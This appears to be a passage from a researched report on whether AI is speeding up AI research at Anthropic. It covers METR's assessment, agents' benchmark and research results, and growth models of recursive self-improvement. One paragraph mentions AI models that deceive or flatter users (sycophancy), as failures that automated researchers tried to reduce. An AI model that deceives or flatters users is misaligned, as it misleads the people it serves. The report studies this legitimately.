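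Anthropic's staff give much higher estimates of their own productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median estimate was about four times the output they would have without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that by October, staff were reporting gains of up to 12-fold in informal polls. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

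Better measurements have become hard to get. In February, METR (2026) reported that a growing number of developers wouldn't join its new trial because they didn't want to do any of their tasks without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate how much AI speeds up developers' work.

Even if AI makes one person 12 times as fast, the company as a whole speeds up by less. Suppose half the time on a project goes to work that AI speeds up 12-fold, and half goes to waiting for training runs and decisions. The project then takes ½ + ½/12 = 0.54 of the original time, so it goes only 1.85 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts that haven't sped up limit the whole. Anthropic has already reached such a limit, because Claude writes code faster than people can review it. A team can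 do better than the law predicts if it can reorganise its work around the slow parts, and Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change. In a retrospective test, such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website.

### An outside estimate

METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up its own development.

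METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the summary quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Including unreleased models raised the figure, since Anthropic's own previous estimate, made without the newest models, was 1.7.

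METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the current acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, that means it would be about 1.2 times the original pace without AI assistance. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that the 1.9 figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. One possible reason for the drop, which METR acknowledges, is that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, making normal progress afterwards look like acceleration.

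Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could be another cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures since 2023. Separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. People developed the first reasoning models before AI wrote much of the companies' code, so progress can speed up without AI doing the research. But reasoning models appeared during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, so they probably don't explain all of the later increase.

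Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that revealing what drives the speed-up could show other developers how to achieve it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That concern is reasonable, but the removals mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement. METR accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. According to thezvi, its team hadn't expected much acceleration, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation for its findings.

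METR concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research, but staff told METR that most of the acceleration came from AI helping people rather than working alone.

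### What agents can do alone

Agents do best when a computer can score their work. Anthropic gives each model it releases code that trains a small network and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible without failing a set of checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it doesn't carry over to real training runs.

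Agents have also done well on the problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which required them to come up with their own experiments. The weak model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and the strong model learns from those labels. The strong model is expected to score at least as well as the weak model, and at most as well as it would after training on correct labels.

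Suppose these scores are 60 and 80. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap, which would be a score of 64.6. Claude agents closed 97%, which would be 79.4. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, probably several times as many as the two people, but cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 an hour. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

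Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) tested more problems in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. But the failures were "well-characterized", meaning that someone had already identified each one and found a way to measure it, which is often a large part of the research. Ten failures in small models are also a narrow basis for predicting how agents would do on the largest models.

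Agents did much worse on open-ended research. In the 2026 "shadow evaluations", they had six days and $3,000 to work on two unpublished research questions, and scored 2 out of 6 on one and 1 out of 6 on the other. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the results suggest that more time and money don't make up for what the agents lacked.

AI systems may lack the ability to recognise a good idea. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between the two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), newer models scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing.

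With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% roughly 95% of the time. The best model's 60% is therefore barely distinguishable from luck, and a score a little below 50% doesn't mean a model prefers bad proposals. Human experts also disagree fairly often, so some pairs may have no clear right answer. Still, newer models improved quickly on nearly everything else in these months, and their scores on this task show no sign of similar improvement.

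Anthropic tested models on smaller research decisions, with more encouraging results. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

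The 64% win rate doesn't show that the model has better judgement than the researchers, because the test uses moments at which people had chosen badly, so even an ordinary suggestion could win. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, the model would win about 42% of the time.

### Why measurable work is easier

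An agent that can score its own attempts doesn't need to know in advance which idea is good. If one idea in twenty works and each test costs $100, the agent can try all twenty for $2,000 and keep the best. If each test instead needs a $1 million training run, trying all twenty costs $20 million, and a researcher who can narrow the list to four saves $16 million. Judgement is most valuable when tests are expensive or nobody has decided what to measure.

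When companies train models with reinforcement learning, they can easily reward code that passes its tests. Rewarding a good choice of research topic is much harder, because it may take years to find out whether the choice was right. Language models asked to find scientific laws showed a similar weakness in judgment, often submitting a worse formula than one they had already tried.

METR (2026) has proposed comparing how much improvement people and AI agents can achieve on the same budget. It calls the budget at which people start to achieve more the "expenditure horizon". METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent that finds cheap gains and then gets stuck would have a short horizon, even if it was impressive at first.

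### When a loop speeds itself up

AI can make research faster without causing an explosion. A simple model shows what an explosion would take. Let A be the capability of AI, and suppose that AI does all the research, so that research effort grows in proportion to A. Then

percentage growth rate of A = c × A^x × A^(−y) = c × A^(x−y)

Here c is a constant and x is the return to research effort, so doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^x. The exponent y measures how fast ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of A divides the growth rate for a given effort by 2^y. Doubling A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(x−y) overall, and the next doubling takes 2^(y−x) times as long as the last.

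| x − y | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 0 | Same | 10 years |
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 20.2 years |

With x − y = 0.2, the doubling times add up to less than eight years no matter how many doublings there are, so under the formula, capability becomes infinite on a fixed date. Some physical limit would stop the growth, but possibly only after an enormous increase. With x − y = −0.2, AI still becomes about a thousand times more capable in 20 years, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

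Past progress is evidence about the sign of x − y. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that in the conventional model, an explosion follows if the quality of algorithms has grown faster than the research inputs that produced it. For example, if research inputs doubled every two years while algorithms doubled in quality every year, both at a steady rate, the formula would imply that x is twice y. But measurements of past algorithmic progress, including the one by Ho and colleagues, are too rough to show whether x is greater than y.

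Another assumption in the model is that extra researchers are always useful. A million copies of an agent can test a million ideas at once, but an experiment that depends on another's result can't start until the other ends. Epoch AI therefore adds a limit on how much research can usefully happen in parallel. Whether the loop explodes then depends partly on how quickly better technology raises that limit.

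METR's estimate doesn't show the sign of x − y either. When a company gives every researcher a capable assistant, its research effort jumps and progress speeds up. If ideas are getting harder to find fast enough, the pace will later fall back unless effort keeps growing. A pace that kept rising as each new model was used in the research would be better evidence, but one year of data is too little to show that.

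### Is the loop strong enough?

The futurist Ramez Naam, in a guest post on the blog *Noahpinion*, estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple model of a loop that weak, each gain in capability leads to another gain a fifth to a tenth as large. At a fifth, the gains add up to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25. AI would then add about a quarter to the progress that comes from people and new computers, and progress would stop without them.

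Naam argues, in part, that real research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. On OpenAI's internal research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance of completing all ten is 0.86^10, or 22%. On METR's coding benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take people three hours. Naam accepts that the tasks are different and the comparison is loose. Naam also cites a graph from Anthropic in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none entirely alone.

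These figures are good evidence that AI couldn't run a research programme by itself in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because the loop doesn't need full autonomy. If people fix the 14% of tasks that AI fails, it still saves time on the other 86%. Naam also wrote before METR published its assessment. That assessment suggests a stronger effect, at least at Anthropic, than a loop of this strength would produce. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that better data are needed.

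In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who trains language models, accepts that models will become central to AI development but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear than exponential. Lambert lists three requirements for runaway improvement: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each improvement must lead to a bigger one, and the process must not lose efficiency.

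Lambert expects losses because the research that agents can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's loss on a test set, but that doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. Improving one measure can also make others worse. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. The best researchers make many ideas work together, and a test with a single score doesn't measure that skill. Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. This corresponds to a large y in the growth model.

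Whether progress looks linear depends partly on the scale. Naam cites a rule of thumb from Epoch AI that each five-point gain on Epoch's capability index roughly doubles the length of the tasks a model can do. Steady progress of ten points a year would be a straight line on the index, but task length would quadruple every year. So even if Lambert is right that progress is linear, the world could still change very quickly.

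Anthropic has a good answer to the objection that models lack research judgement. Breakthrough ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at this kind of work. Even if it never develops good research judgement, people can choose the directions while it does the rest, so each researcher can steer much more work. Anthropic also suggests that models may eventually acquire judgement, as they did the ability to explain jokes.

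The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. METR's findings fit a company in which people choose the directions and AI does much of the work. The claim that AI will later develop judgement too rests largely on the 129 wrong turns, and the *TASTE* rerun is evidence against it.

thezvi argues that the acceleration has already come sooner than many sceptics expected. Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. thezvi adds that METR found no clear bottleneck ahead, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data on who leads its research tasks and gets Claude leading most of them by mid-2027 and nearly full automation by the end of that year. The surprise is a fair point against confident sceptics. But Todd's extrapolation assumes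 that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones, and the tests of judgement suggest that they are harder.

### Computing power for experiments

Testing a new training method takes computing power, whether a person or an AI thought of it. Greenblatt's exponents show how much this could matter. Suppose x is 0.6 and y is 0.4. Then x − y is 0.2, and each doubling is faster than the last, which leads to an explosion. If AI with the same research ability multiplies only the labour while computing power stays fixed, the effective return to research falls to 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33. Then x − y is −0.07, and each doubling takes 1.05 times as long as the last, so progress gradually slows.

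Kwa points out, however, that computing power has been tripling every year. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even with no gain in labour. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast. The growth in computing power comes from chip factories, power stations and investors, so it could continue for a while without AI causing any of it, or stop for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic lists chip production and electricity grids among the things that might hold progress back.

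More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments, so the supply of chips limits research less. But results from small experiments don't always hold for large models, as the agents' method for supervising stronger models showed. Answering some questions requires a large training run, and a company can afford only a few of those.

METR saw no evidence that a shortage of computing power for experiments or training would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so outside readers can't check whether the company has enough computing power or has found ways to use less.

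### Data where nobody can score the answer

A model can't practise choosing a company's strategy the way it can practise writing proofs or code. The result may take years to appear, luck affects it, and nobody can rerun the decision to see how an alternative would have turned out. A model would therefore learn less from a thousand such decisions than from a thousand proofs that Lean has checked.

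Developers can ask people to rate a model's answers, but the model then learns what the raters like. Lambert observes that models' writing has more or less levelled off at the limits of human taste, partly because people want conflicting things from it. Models have much more room to improve at AI research, but Lambert expects them to level off there too, because the goal is too broad to reduce to a few scores.

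This limit affects AI research less than many other fields, since developers can train a new model and measure it. But they mostly measure what is easy to measure. Anthropic's index favours tasks with checkable answers, so METR's doubling may not apply to less well-defined work. A loop guided by such an index could produce models that improve every few months at mathematics and code, but much more slowly at deciding what to work on.

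Some of the missing data may come from people using the systems. When an engineer corrects Claude or takes over from it, the correction contains information about what the engineer wanted, but these data accumulate only as fast as people work. Anthropic reports that its staff have had to correct Claude or take over from it less and less over the past year. On the most open-ended engineering tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Another copy of Claude judged which attempts succeeded, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

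### Experiments in the physical world

Software research needs few physical experiments, so it could speed up a great deal while other sciences don't. Anthropic notes that a model can't find out what a drug does over decades of use without waiting decades. If a drug takes ten years to develop and eight of those go to trials, AI that did all the other work instantly would only cut development to eight years, making it 1.25 times as fast.

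Chip manufacturing also slows the loop. An AI system might design a better chip in a day, but a company would still have to make it, test it and install it in large numbers before using it to train models. As software improves faster, waiting for hardware takes up a larger share of each cycle.

Simulation can replace some experiments when we know the laws well enough, as we do for satellite orbits. Finding laws could therefore help AI systems improve themselves by reducing the experiments they need. For example, a system that had learned how molecules actually bind could reject thousands of bad drug candidates without laboratory tests. The co-folding models that kept ATP in an altered pocket weren't reliable enough for that, and even a much better model would need laboratory tests wherever its predictions went beyond the data.
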